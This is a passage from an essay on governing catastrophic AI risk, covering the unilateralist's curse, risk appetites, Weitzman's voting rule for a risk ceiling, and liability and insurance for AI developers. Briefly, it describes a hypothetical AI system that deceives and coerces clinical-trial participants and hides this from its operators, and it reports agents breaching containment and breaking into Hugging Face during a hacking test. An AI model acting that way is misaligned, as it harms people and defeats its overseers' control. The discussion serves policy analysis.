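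In the essay's example, each scientist in a group must decide whether to write a paper that is, at the outset, equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each gets a private signal that is right 75% of the time, and the paper comes out if any of them writes it. The stakes are even, meaning that publishing a bad paper would be as bad as failing to publish a good one.

Suppose there are 15 scientists and everyone writes if their signal is good. A scientist with a good signal can reason that writing matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which they would do only if all their signals were bad. The good signal cancels one of the bad ones, leaving 13. Each signal shifts the odds by a factor of three, so the odds against the paper are 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1. The scientist should therefore stay silent, so everyone following their own signal cannot be an equilibrium (a set of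 strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone).

But if everyone reasons this way, they will all stay silent whatever their signals, and silence will no longer be evidence of anything. A scientist with a good signal should then trust it and write, which starts the argument again. Randomising breaks this loop. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same strategy, each scientist with a good signal writes about 15% of the time, and those with bad signals never write. Silence from the other 14 then makes the odds 3 to 1 against the paper, which cancels the good signal's odds of 3 to 1 in favour, so the scientist has no reason to prefer writing or staying silent.

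| How the 15 scientists decide | A bad paper comes out | A good paper stays unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own signal | 99% | almost never |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| One chosen scientist decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Rational caution cuts the chance of a harmful publication by more than half. It also keeps that chance from climbing towards certainty as the group grows, and in this example the chance settles near 42%. If the scientists want to be 70% sure before publishing, the chance of a harmful publication with 15 scientists drops to about 12%, but they then fail to publish a good paper about two times in three.

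Forty-three per cent is still a poor result for a group of perfectly rational altruists. Across good and bad papers, they make the wrong decision 30% of the time, while one member chosen arbitrarily, by height, would be wrong 25% of the time. The group does badly because its members cannot talk to one another or agree on who should decide. Bostrom and his colleagues would not dispute this. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), includes a similar example with signals that are right 75% of the time, and concludes that each actor should act on a favourable signal only some of the time. The reply therefore corrects a common misreading of the curse and strengthens the case for deciding together.

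The remaining dispute is about how people behave. The essay cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality, and a jury experiment in which individuals, though not whole groups, behaved much as the theory predicts. An older experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman suggests otherwise. Buyers in it bid for an item whose value only the seller knew, so a seller's acceptance was a sign that the item was worth less. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares their bids with the predictions of several theories. Buyers who fully accounted for this sign were predicted to bid about 3.00 on average, and buyers who ignored it completely 3.56. The actual average was 3.78. In another version, in which ignoring the information makes people bid too little, buyers averaged 0.74 when they should have bid 1.00.

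Companies that bid frequently can learn from overpaying, but someone considering a step that could cause a catastrophe has usually never faced the decision before and, if it goes wrong, will not face it again. They are more like the laboratory buyers than the experienced firms, so it would be unwise to count on them to correct themselves.

### The mavericks

Bostrom and his colleagues themselves raise another objection, that history seems to favour people who ignored the majority. In their 2013 version they admit that the principle of conformity could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, and they call this embarrassing. Their main example in 2016 is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who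 could have leaked the papers presumably thought it wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several answers to the objection that mavericks have often done good by acting alone. People may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. In Ellsberg's case, a vote on releasing the Pentagon Papers could have included the American public, which might well have wanted the information. The principle of conformity may also be more useful now than it would have been in the past. If scholars once deferred far too much to authority, the curse could have done good by pushing them towards independence. Science now rewards originality, so that benefit may have disappeared.

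The working paper also answers that humanity's past successes may have been luck. A gambler can win a foolish bet, though he is unlikely to keep winning foolish bets for centuries. But if all the bets are part of one large bet on science and innovation, humanity may have needed to be lucky only once, and the long run of successes would be less impressive than it looks.

These answers lead to different advice. If mavericks were lucky, people should adopt the principle. But if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, and that conformity persists, removing the curse alone could make things worse, as the working paper points out. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree, in which case a deliberate principle would add little. Nobody has measured the relative strength of the two biases,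 which probably varies by field.

The working paper also warns that a norm of deferring to one's group makes powerful groups stronger. A cartel of mafia bosses, for example, does less harm if each boss walks out whenever he disagrees. For share preservation, such a norm adds to the danger that a coalition formed to restrain reckless actors will turn against small holders.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, takes the objection further. It lists people who acted alone and did great good, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that society already discourages dissent through social pressure, punishment and loss of funding, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. In the few areas that call for special caution, such as weapons technology,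 it claims that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor.

The essay's examples are weaker than they look. Tubman acted against slaveholders who did not share her aims, so the model does not apply to her. Semmelweis could test his idea on a ward and stop if it failed. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, another of the essay's heroes, is famous for holding back in 1983, when he judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Horsepox also counts against the claim about dangerous technology, since the researchers were well-meaning by most accounts and experts disagreed about how dangerous the work was.

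History is also biased evidence here, because anyone who can look back on it lives in a world where no gamble has yet wiped out humanity. A thousand years of successful mavericks is some evidence about steps whose failures people can survive and learn from, but much weaker evidence about a step whose failure would leave nobody to record it. The essay is right, though, that vague appeals to the curse are a poor substitute for evidence about a particular danger.

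In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2016) agreed with the model but argued that society already manages the curse in many areas. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people expect to fail, because the market benefits from the few that succeed. He also doubted that a single city would start to cool the planet over the world's objections, because countries have learned to settle such matters through long negotiations.

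Armstrong thought that the curse still mattered for rare disasters, for areas with little regulation and for new technologies. Society prepares badly for rare disasters because it forgets them, and with so little data the experts' estimates depend heavily on their models and end up far apart, which makes the curse stronger. His example of weak regulation was leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to catch pollution. He placed future AI in all three categories. His argument implies that actors most need to restrain themselves when no later safeguard would keep their mistake from harming others.

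### One common good

Every actor in the model wants the same thing, and their estimates of a step's value differ only because they make mistakes about its single true value, V*. A commenter under the "mostly good" essay pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow without this assumption. Bostrom and his colleagues acknowledge the restriction in the working paper, noting that selfish actors can go wrong simply because what benefits them may harm everyone else. Later work has used the curse's name for other problems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to a race between rivals who each gain from winning.

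The earlier example of the laboratory and the ruler shows how much this matters. Suppose that success is worth 1 to each, so that the loss from catastrophe is 99 for the laboratory and 4 for the ruler. At the laboratory's mistaken estimate of a 0.1% risk, the step seems worth +0.9 to it, but at the true risk of 5% it is worth −4. Sharing evidence could reveal the error, and so might asking why nobody else had gone ahead.

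The ruler knows the true figure, and the step is worth +0.75 to him. He may notice that he alone wants to go ahead, but he can infer from the others' refusal only that they have more to lose. He could lose a vote on the step, but he has not misjudged the danger, so the principle of conformity gives him no reason to accept the result.

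## The view that differing appetites for risk call for a shared limit

Two parties can agree on every fact about a gamble and still disagree about whether to take it. Suppose an AI project will either double what its owner has or end everything for everyone, and all parties agree that the chance of the second outcome is 40%. Any remaining disagreement is about what the outcomes are worth.

### Double or end everything

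Economists describe differing appetites for risk with a utility function, which gives each level of holdings a number for how good its owner thinks it is. Suppose an owner's present holdings have utility 1, the end of everything has utility 0, and a gamble ends everything with probability p and otherwise doubles the holdings. For a risk-neutral owner, twice as much is twice as good, so the gamble's expected utility is 2 × (1 − p), which is more than 1 as long as p is below 50%.

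Many people value each extra unit less than the one before. If utility grows with the square root of holdings, doubling them multiplies utility by only about 1.41, and the owner should take the gamble only if p is below 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. A bystander whose holdings stay the same gains nothing from the gamble and could die, so they should accept no risk at all.

At 40%, the risk-neutral owner goes ahead, and the cautious owner and the bystander object. Evidence could lead the two owners to agree if it showed that the true chance was 10%, which both would accept, or 60%, which both would refuse. Evidence that it was between 29% and 50% would only make their disagreement clearer. Averaging their appetites for risk does not help either. In Bostrom and his colleagues' model, actors who average their estimates get closer to the step's true value, but there is no true appetite for risk, so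 an average of several appetites is only a compromise.

Repeating the gamble shows how far the owner's interests can diverge from everyone else's. With a 40% chance of catastrophe in each round, a risk-neutral owner's expected holdings grow by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per round, or about 6.2 over ten rounds. The chance that anyone survives all ten is 0.6^10, or about 1 in 165, and the average is high only because the owner would then have 1,024 times as much. By the owner's own standard, it would still be a mistake to stop after nine rounds.

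An owner who cares only about relative influence would stop sooner. If everyone else's holdings stay the same, an owner with a share s of the world's resources who doubles their holdings raises that share to 2s/(1 + s), so they will accept any risk p below (1 − s)/2. That limit is 49.5% for an owner with 1% of the world's resources, 25% for one with half, and 5% for one with nine-tenths. Starting from 1%, such an owner would take the 40% gamble five times, if the world survived each one, and then stop with about 24% of the world's resources. The chance of surviving all five gambles is about 8%.

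### Tyler Cowen's question

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a similar gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said yes and that he felt very strongly about it.

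Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths could not interact, because a second Earth would be worth less if humanity might have settled it anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know that the odds were real, but he was willing to set those doubts aside and "take the pure hypothetical".

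Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, and cited the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a game has an infinite expected payoff because the prize doubles each time the chance of winning it halves, yet almost every player wins very little. Bankman-Fried answered that repeated play might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Each round of Cowen's game adds only 2% to the expected value. Ten rounds add 22%, but the chance of surviving all ten is about one in 840. A player who always prefers one more round is therefore certain to lose everything eventually.

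A serious argument supports Bankman-Fried's position. A person's second million dollars does less for them than the first, which is why people are cautious with their own money. But an additional, equally happy life seems to be worth just as much however many there already are. Someone who adds up welfare in this way has no obvious reason to be cautious about the total. Bankman-Fried conceded in the interview that expected-value calculations become very hard to make sense of once infinite amounts of happiness are possible, and he thought the problem mattered.

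The argument is much weaker from the point of view of the people already alive. Cowen's game puts all the gains on a new planet, so the people on this one face a 49% chance of destruction and gain nothing. A utilitarian who counts possible people as much as actual ones can accept the gamble on their behalf, but few of the people alive would accept it for themselves. Bankman-Fried is therefore a different kind of reckless principal from the ruler with a 20% threshold, who takes the risk because he leaves other people out of his calculation. Bankman-Fried counted everyone and arrived at a higher threshold.

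In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud at FTX. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Kaplan cited testimony by Caroline Ellison, a fellow executive and former girlfriend, that Bankman-Fried would be happy to flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it twice as good. A risk-neutral gambler would be indifferent between taking and refusing that bet. Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* quotes Kaplan describing him as a man willing to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life and civilization".

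An answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what someone would actually do, and Ellison was recalling a private conversation. The courtroom argument is more informative, because both sides accepted that Bankman-Fried acted on calculation. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that his lawyer told the court he decides with "math in his head" and without malice. The prosecutor replied that Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the math justified it. Judge Kaplan said that he had weighed the risk of getting caught against the probability of large gains. Better information would not have reformed a man who reasoned like that unless it changed his estimate of the risks and gains.

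### The strongest preference sets the level

An actor's appetite for risk matters most to others when it can act without them. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, modelled this situation using geoengineering, in which a country would spray reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. He cites a rough cost estimate of about eight billion dollars a year, so one determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone.

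Economists have studied the opposite problem, free-riding, for much longer. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to leave it to the others, and the world does too little. Cooling the planet directly is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone, and the world may do too much. Weitzman calls that country the free driver.

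In Weitzman's model, each nation i has a preferred level x_i, which all its citizens share. The actual level, y, is the same for everybody, and producing more costs nothing. If nations could freely undo what others do, there would be no settled outcome, because each would keep reversing the others. Weitzman assumes that they cannot, so y equals the largest x_i. The nation with that preference, the free driver, gets the level it wants, and everyone else gets too much.

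The model applies to AI if y is the chance of catastrophe that everyone faces and x_i is the chance that holder i would accept for the gains that come with it. Building advanced AI systems is expensive, but a firm that already has a capable system may be able to skip a safety test or let the system run unsupervised at little cost. If that led to extinction, nobody could undo it.

In Bostrom's unilateralist's curse, the group member with the highest estimate of an action's value decides for everyone, while in Weitzman's free-driver model it is the member with the strongest preference. A shared limit on risk-taking can be applied without knowing which of the two led to a firm's decision. A ceiling of 0.1% stops both the ruler and the honest laboratory, provided that someone other than the laboratory checks its estimate of the risk.

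### Three quarters to raise, one quarter to lower

Weitzman derives a voting rule for choosing the level of a ceiling. He supposes that a person loses λ for each unit by which the level exceeds the one they prefer, and 1 − λ for each unit by which it falls short. Someone who considers an excess three times as bad as an equal shortfall has λ = 3/4. Everyone in the model has the same λ and differs only in the level they prefer.

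The rule comes from comparing the gains and losses from raising the level by one small unit. Let F be the fraction of people who already have as much as they want or more. Raising the level makes each of them worse off by λ, for a total loss of λ × F. It makes everyone else better off by 1 − λ, for a total gain of (1 − λ) × (1 − F). The gain exceeds the loss only when 1 − F is greater than λ. With λ = 3/4, the level should therefore rise only while more than three quarters of people want it higher.

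Weitzman turns this into a voting procedure in which raising the level takes three quarters of the votes and lowering it takes only one quarter. He proves that the level no rival proposal can defeat is also the one that minimises the total loss. If λ is 1/2, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote, and the median voter decides.

Suppose eleven equal holders share one annual chance of catastrophe, measured in units of 0.01%. Ten prefer 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and the boldest prefers 30. The table shows the total loss under several rules, counting too much risk as three times as bad as too little.

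| Who sets the level | Resulting level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The boldest holder, acting alone | 30 | 191 |
| A simple majority | 5 | 20 |
| Three quarters to raise, one quarter to lower | 2 | 16 |
| Unanimity, starting from zero | 0 | 19 |

At level 1, nine of the eleven holders (82%) want more, so the level rises to 2. At level 2, only eight (73%) want more, so it stops there. The boldest holder could claim to want 300 instead of 30 without changing the result, because every vote for more counts the same, no matter how much more the voter wants. When holders act alone, that same holder could impose 300 on everyone.

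Weitzman acknowledges that his result depends heavily on how he sets up the losses. He calls the assumption that everyone has the same λ very strong and admits that he cannot give it a firm foundation. It is least plausible where appetites for risk differ, since people who want a lower ceiling probably also think that exceeding it is worse. Such differences in λ change the voting threshold fairly little, though. If everyone who wanted less considered too much 99 times as bad as too little, while those who wanted more considered it three times as bad, the level should rise only while at least about 80% wanted it higher. But that calculation still gives each person the same total weight of 1 to divide between the two errors, and someone facing death may think their stake deserves more weight.

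Another problem is that the model makes each person's loss grow at a constant rate as soon as the level moves away from their favourite. People who chose that level by weighing gains against dangers would hardly notice a small move, because its gains and dangers would nearly cancel out, but they would mind a large move much more. With losses shaped like that, a very bold or very timid holder would pull the best level towards its own favourite, and a vote that counts only which side people are on would miss the best level slightly.

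Weitzman chose three to one "somewhat arbitrarily" and suggested that a more cautious person might prefer a four-fifths majority and a less cautious person a two-thirds majority. He wrote that the parties would ideally settle the figure at a constitutional convention, before the technology was an actual threat and while each was still unsure which side it would take in later votes.

### Whose tolerance counts

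Weitzman gives each country votes in proportion to its population, though his theorem holds for any weights that people agree on beforehand. Share preservation seems to call for giving each principal votes in proportion to its resources, since a vote on how much risk the world runs is a form of influence over the future.

Weighting votes by resources has some merit, because large holders have more material wealth to lose, and an owner who cares about relative influence becomes more cautious as its share grows. But a holder with just over 25% could then force the ceiling down alone, and a small group with 75% could raise it for billions of people who get none of the gains. Weighting by resources would also give successful gamblers more votes, which one person, one vote would not. The gambler who wins five rounds and ends up with 24% of everything would have almost enough votes to block any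 increase, or to demand something in return for allowing one.

Rich and poor people also each have only one life to lose in a catastrophe. This is a good reason to give each person one vote on the total risk, even if resources stay as unequal as they are now. Such a vote would still leave out people not yet born, who would lose the most from extinction and cannot vote under any system.

Voting by country also distorts the count. In Weitzman's model, all citizens agree with their government, so it makes no difference whether they vote separately or as a bloc. If 51% of a real country wanted a higher ceiling and its government cast all of its votes that way, the other 49% would count as supporters of a risk they oppose.

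Any rule that takes cautious people seriously has to deal with the bystander who accepts no risk at all. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) examines how an organisation's decision rule changes its appetite for risk. When every member must approve a project, the organisation behaves roughly like the member who values the project least, and becomes more risk-averse than its members typically are. When any one member can approve it, the organisation behaves like the member who values it most, and seeks risk. If two members each have an independent 50% chance of approving a project, it goes ahead 25% of the time under unanimity and 75% of the time if either can approve it alone.

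Requiring unanimity would therefore let the most timid actor decide, just as free action lets the boldest decide. Under Weitzman's rule, a holder who wants zero risk has no more power than one who wants slightly less than the present level, because each casts one vote to lower it. Blocking an increase takes a quarter of all voters. That minority can still be wrong, and it need not convince anyone else that it is right, but it will be much larger than one eccentric.

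Many bystanders would also accept some risk if they thought about the alternatives. They benefit if the project's owner shares the gains. If the project left a risk-neutral bystander 25% better off, they should accept any chance of extinction below 20%. AI might also make other disasters less likely. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of going extinct by 2100, with AI responsible for about 10 percentage points of it. If AI could halve the remaining 6.7 points, a bystander who cared only about surviving should accept a little over 3% of extra risk from AI.

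*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the highest chance of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The planner would give up a great deal of consumption to avoid even small long-run risks. Several leaders of AI companies have mentioned chances of roughly 10% to 25% and kept building. They may tolerate a lot of risk, or they may believe that rivals would build the same systems anyway.

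### What people say they would accept

A few surveys suggest what a public vote might decide. Researchers put several such choices to 933 Australians and compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a world in which AI had solved climate change and lengthened lives by 20 years.

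Under Weitzman's rule, a quarter of the votes can block an increase, so these respondents would keep the ceiling below 1% even for gains that large. The exact ceiling would depend on what the most cautious quarter would accept. Four in five respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

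In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares the present danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 330 people per aircraft, that is roughly 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times his figure of about 150 for commercial flights. The comparison converts a small chance of one enormous disaster into expected deaths each year, as a risk-neutral person would. People who fear extinction more than the same number of separate deaths would consider the gap even wider.

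Answers like these are easy to give, because respondents do not have to go without a cure or a pay rise while they wait. An American poll suggests that the concern may not be strong. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on 3,008 registered voters interviewed in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The poll asked how likely people thought extinction was, not how much risk they would accept, so it does not contradict the Australian results. But it suggests that voters might not punish a government that ignored their stated limit.

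Laboratories and the public may differ over AI risk partly because they use numbers differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Better evidence might bring the two sides closer together if a researcher's 10% means "I don't know", but not if the researcher means a literal 10% and considers that risk worth taking.

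### Dividing the permitted risk

A vote on the total amount of risk does not determine who may create it. Weitzman could ignore this question because everyone in his model experiences the same cooling, whoever sprays the particles. He thought this might make a free-driver problem slightly easier to solve than cutting emissions, where countries must first agree on who pays. With AI, the firm that takes a risk usually keeps most of the gains, so every firm would want the permitted risk for itself.

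One way to settle this is to divide the permitted risk in proportion to each holder's resources. Suppose the world allows a total chance of catastrophe of 1%, and 100 holders each have 1% of its resources. Each may then create a chance of 0.01%, which keeps the total at about 1% if their risks are independent. When holders have unequal resources, a holder with share s_i may create a chance of 1 − (1 − P)^s_i, where P is the permitted total. Because the shares add up to 1, multiplying the holders' chances of avoiding catastrophe gives exactly 1 − P. With P at 1%, a holder with 30% of the world's resources may create a chance of about 0.3%.

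Dividing the allowed risk in proportion to resources has the practical advantage that firms can't increase their total allowance by splitting or merging. If every firm were instead allowed to create a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, a firm could double its allowance by splitting in two.

Holders could trade allowances, much as fishing boats in some countries trade quotas. A laboratory planning a project with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe would need the allowances of about 50 of the 100 equal holders, so it would have to persuade the holders of about half the world's resources. The ruler with the 5% step could buy every allowance and still have far too few. A cautious holder could buy allowances and leave them unused, which would lower the total risk at that holder's own expense without imposing a veto on everyone. If ten of the 100 holders left theirs unused, the joint chance would fall to about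 0.9%.

The limit must also apply to the total risk over all time, because a catastrophe would be irreversible. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, the same as the combined risk from a hundred actors who each create a 1% chance. To keep the risk for the whole century at 1%, the 100 holders could each create a chance of only 0.0001% a year. An allowance that halved every decade would keep the total bounded for ever, but it would give most of the permitted risk to the people alive first.

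Dividing the permitted risk in proportion to resources is much less fair than it looks. A principal that spends 1% of the world's resources bears most of the loss itself, but when it uses 1% of the permitted risk, nearly all of the danger falls on other people. Suppose that the poorer half of humanity owns 2% of the world's resources. It would receive 2% of the permitted risk, and any gains from it, but would account for half of the deaths in a catastrophe. Setting the total by one person, one vote would let that half block any increase and force a reduction. Giving each person an equal allowance that they could sell would go further, by paying them for the danger they bear. It would also move resources from rich to poor, so it would change the existing shares of resources.

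All of this assumes that somebody can estimate a chance as small as 0.01%, and that the holders' risks are separate. If the AI systems of 50 holders share one flaw, counting its full risk against each holder would count the same danger 50 times.

A shared limit also has to bind the people who want to exceed it. Weitzman imagines an assembly with an executive arm that penalises countries for disobeying, but notes that binding international votes have very few precedents. He admits that he has no good answer to why a country would accept such a limit on its sovereignty, except to ask what the alternatives are. A state that expects to be the boldest has the least reason to sign. It may sign anyway while it is unsure whether it or a rival will first have the means to exceed the limit, because the limit also protects it from everyone else's gambles.

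## The view that rules against harm are enough

A ceiling on risk needs votes, forecasts and an authority strong enough to enforce it. Legal systems handle many everyday dangers with much less. They let people cut down trees and drive to work, and make them pay for any damage they cause. Under a rule against harm, every principal, however capable its AI systems, could likewise take what risks it liked with its own resources, but would be held responsible for any damage it did to others.

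### The case for paying afterwards

A rule against harm seems at first to suit share preservation better than a ceiling does. A principal that needs its rivals' permission to start a project only partly controls its share. Under a rule against harm, others have a claim on that share only after it has damaged theirs. A majority would also find it harder to cripple a small rival, because it would have to prove real damage in court instead of voting that a project looks dangerous.

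The person taking a risk often knows most about it. A householder felling a tree beside a neighbour's garage, for example, knows more about that tree than any agency could. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, with safety rules set in advance. It considers who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability also tends to be cheap to enforce. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that examining conduct in court only after an accident inherently costs less than having a regulator check everyone all the time. With liability, the state doesn't have to forecast the expected harm, as it would to set a tax on risk. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) counts this as a reason to rely on liability as far as possible.

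Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, applied the argument to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He pointed out that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems safe, so no agency can write rules that would ensure their safety. Rules can make firms adopt established precautions, but a firm that expects to pay for its accidents also has a reason to invent new ones.

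A firm also knows what it hopes to gain. A regulator sees the dangers of a new medical system more clearly than the cures it might produce, and the public is more likely to blame the regulator for an accident than for a cure that never arrives.

### How a bill changes a decision

Suppose a firm is about to release an AI system with a 5% chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $100 million. A further safety test would cost the firm $2 million and cut the chance to 1%. The test is worth doing because it would reduce the expected damage by 4% of $100 million, or $4 million. A firm that never pays for accidents would skip the test because it would save nothing, but a firm that must pay for all the damage would run it, spending $2 million to save an expected $4 million.

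If the test cost $6 million, the liable firm would skip it, and on these figures that would be the right decision. No official has to know the cost of the test or the odds of an accident, because a court needs to know only what the accident cost and who caused it.

Now suppose the firm is worth $30 million. No court can collect more than that, so the test saves the firm only 4% of $30 million, or $1.2 million, and the firm skips it. An accident that did $100 billion in damage would cost the firm no more than one that did $100 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

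### When the bill is too large to pay

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a general model of how liability affects care. An actor spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the actor minimises x + p(x) × h. But an actor with assets y, whom victims sue with probability q, minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). It therefore takes too little care whenever it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay in full for the harm.

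Safety rules have a different weakness in this model. The regulator knows the range of harms that actors might cause but cannot tell which actor is which, so it has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's numerical example, possible harms run from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard is to spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for actors who would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest. He then combined the standard with liability:

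| Actors' assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best standard when combined with liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability adds nothing, because no actor fears a lawsuit enough to do more than the standard requires. Yet these actors could pay for 60% of the worst accident and would be sued half the time. A developer whose system killed a million people could pay for a far smaller share of the harm.

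No one can sue after human extinction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Filan raised this as the obvious difficulty with liability, and Weil agreed that ordinary damages cannot cover such cases. The threat of a lawsuit drops out of the actor's calculation, and only the value it puts on its own survival restrains it. Weil also wrote in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation, which is where liability works worst.

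Solvent actors can also misjudge the risk. Shavell extended his model to actors who underestimate the harm they might do, and found that they take even less care. The laboratory described earlier, which believes a 5% risk is 0.1%, would count only a fiftieth of the damages it should expect to pay, and the doomsday sect would ignore them altogether.

### Charging for the near miss

Weil proposes making actors pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

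A jury then concludes that releasing this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would have the court award this sum as punitive damages on top of compensation, so each participant would receive an extra $20 million. He told AXRP that he wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world.

American courts would have to change their practice to make such awards. They normally require proof of malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, added that firms might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

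A further difficulty is that the developer pays the $2 billion only if the trial visibly goes wrong. If the chance of that were one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to face an expected charge of $2 billion. If it were one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. Weil put the largest liability policies now available at about $10 billion, enough to cover the award only if the near miss had at least a one in five chance of happening.

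Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if small warning incidents are rare. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also acknowledged that firms might eliminate these incidents without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer could train its systems out of clumsy deception without removing patient deception. He would therefore make the damages award depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

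Some warnings do arrive, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argued that the failures behind the break-in, weakened safeguards and breached containment, would also occur in the gravest scenarios. This case shows that near misses happen, but not that one would come before the worst dangers.

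### Insurers as judges of risk

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. A developer would then pay for the risk through a premium when it releases a system, long before any trial. An insurer loses money if it sets the premium too low, so it has a reason to examine the developer's precautions and insist on better ones. The requirement would also help with the overconfident laboratory, which would have to convince an insurer more cautious than itself.

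That discipline weakens as the stakes rise. Weil concedes in his 2026 essay that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme, improbable catastrophes, because an insurer that could never pay for one has no more at stake than a hired auditor. Competition could make this worse, since a developer will tend to choose the cheapest quote, which will often come from the insurer that most underestimates the danger. Insurers that keep underpricing ordinary accidents go out of business, but no loss would correct an insurer that underpriced extinction.

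Insurers are also reluctant to cover AI damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies. OpenAI's own coverage is reportedly limited to about $300 million. A flaw in one widely used model could trigger thousands of claims at once, so an insurer could not rely on the premiums of unaffected clients to pay them.

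For losses that exceed private insurance, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. This would multiply the money available to pay a judgment and give each firm a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. He would also let governments cover part of the largest losses. But as Trout notes, governments cannot pay for an existential catastrophe either.

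Trout proposes charging for the risk before anything goes wrong. Developers above a certain scale would pay the government a fee for each training run. To set the fee, officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a survey would ask experts, including the developers, how likely those disasters are. Respondents would earn a bonus for answers that turned out to be more common than other respondents had predicted, which rewards honesty if people expect most others to be honest. Each developer's own answers could be left out when calculating its fee, to remove the temptation to lie.

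### A charge on danger

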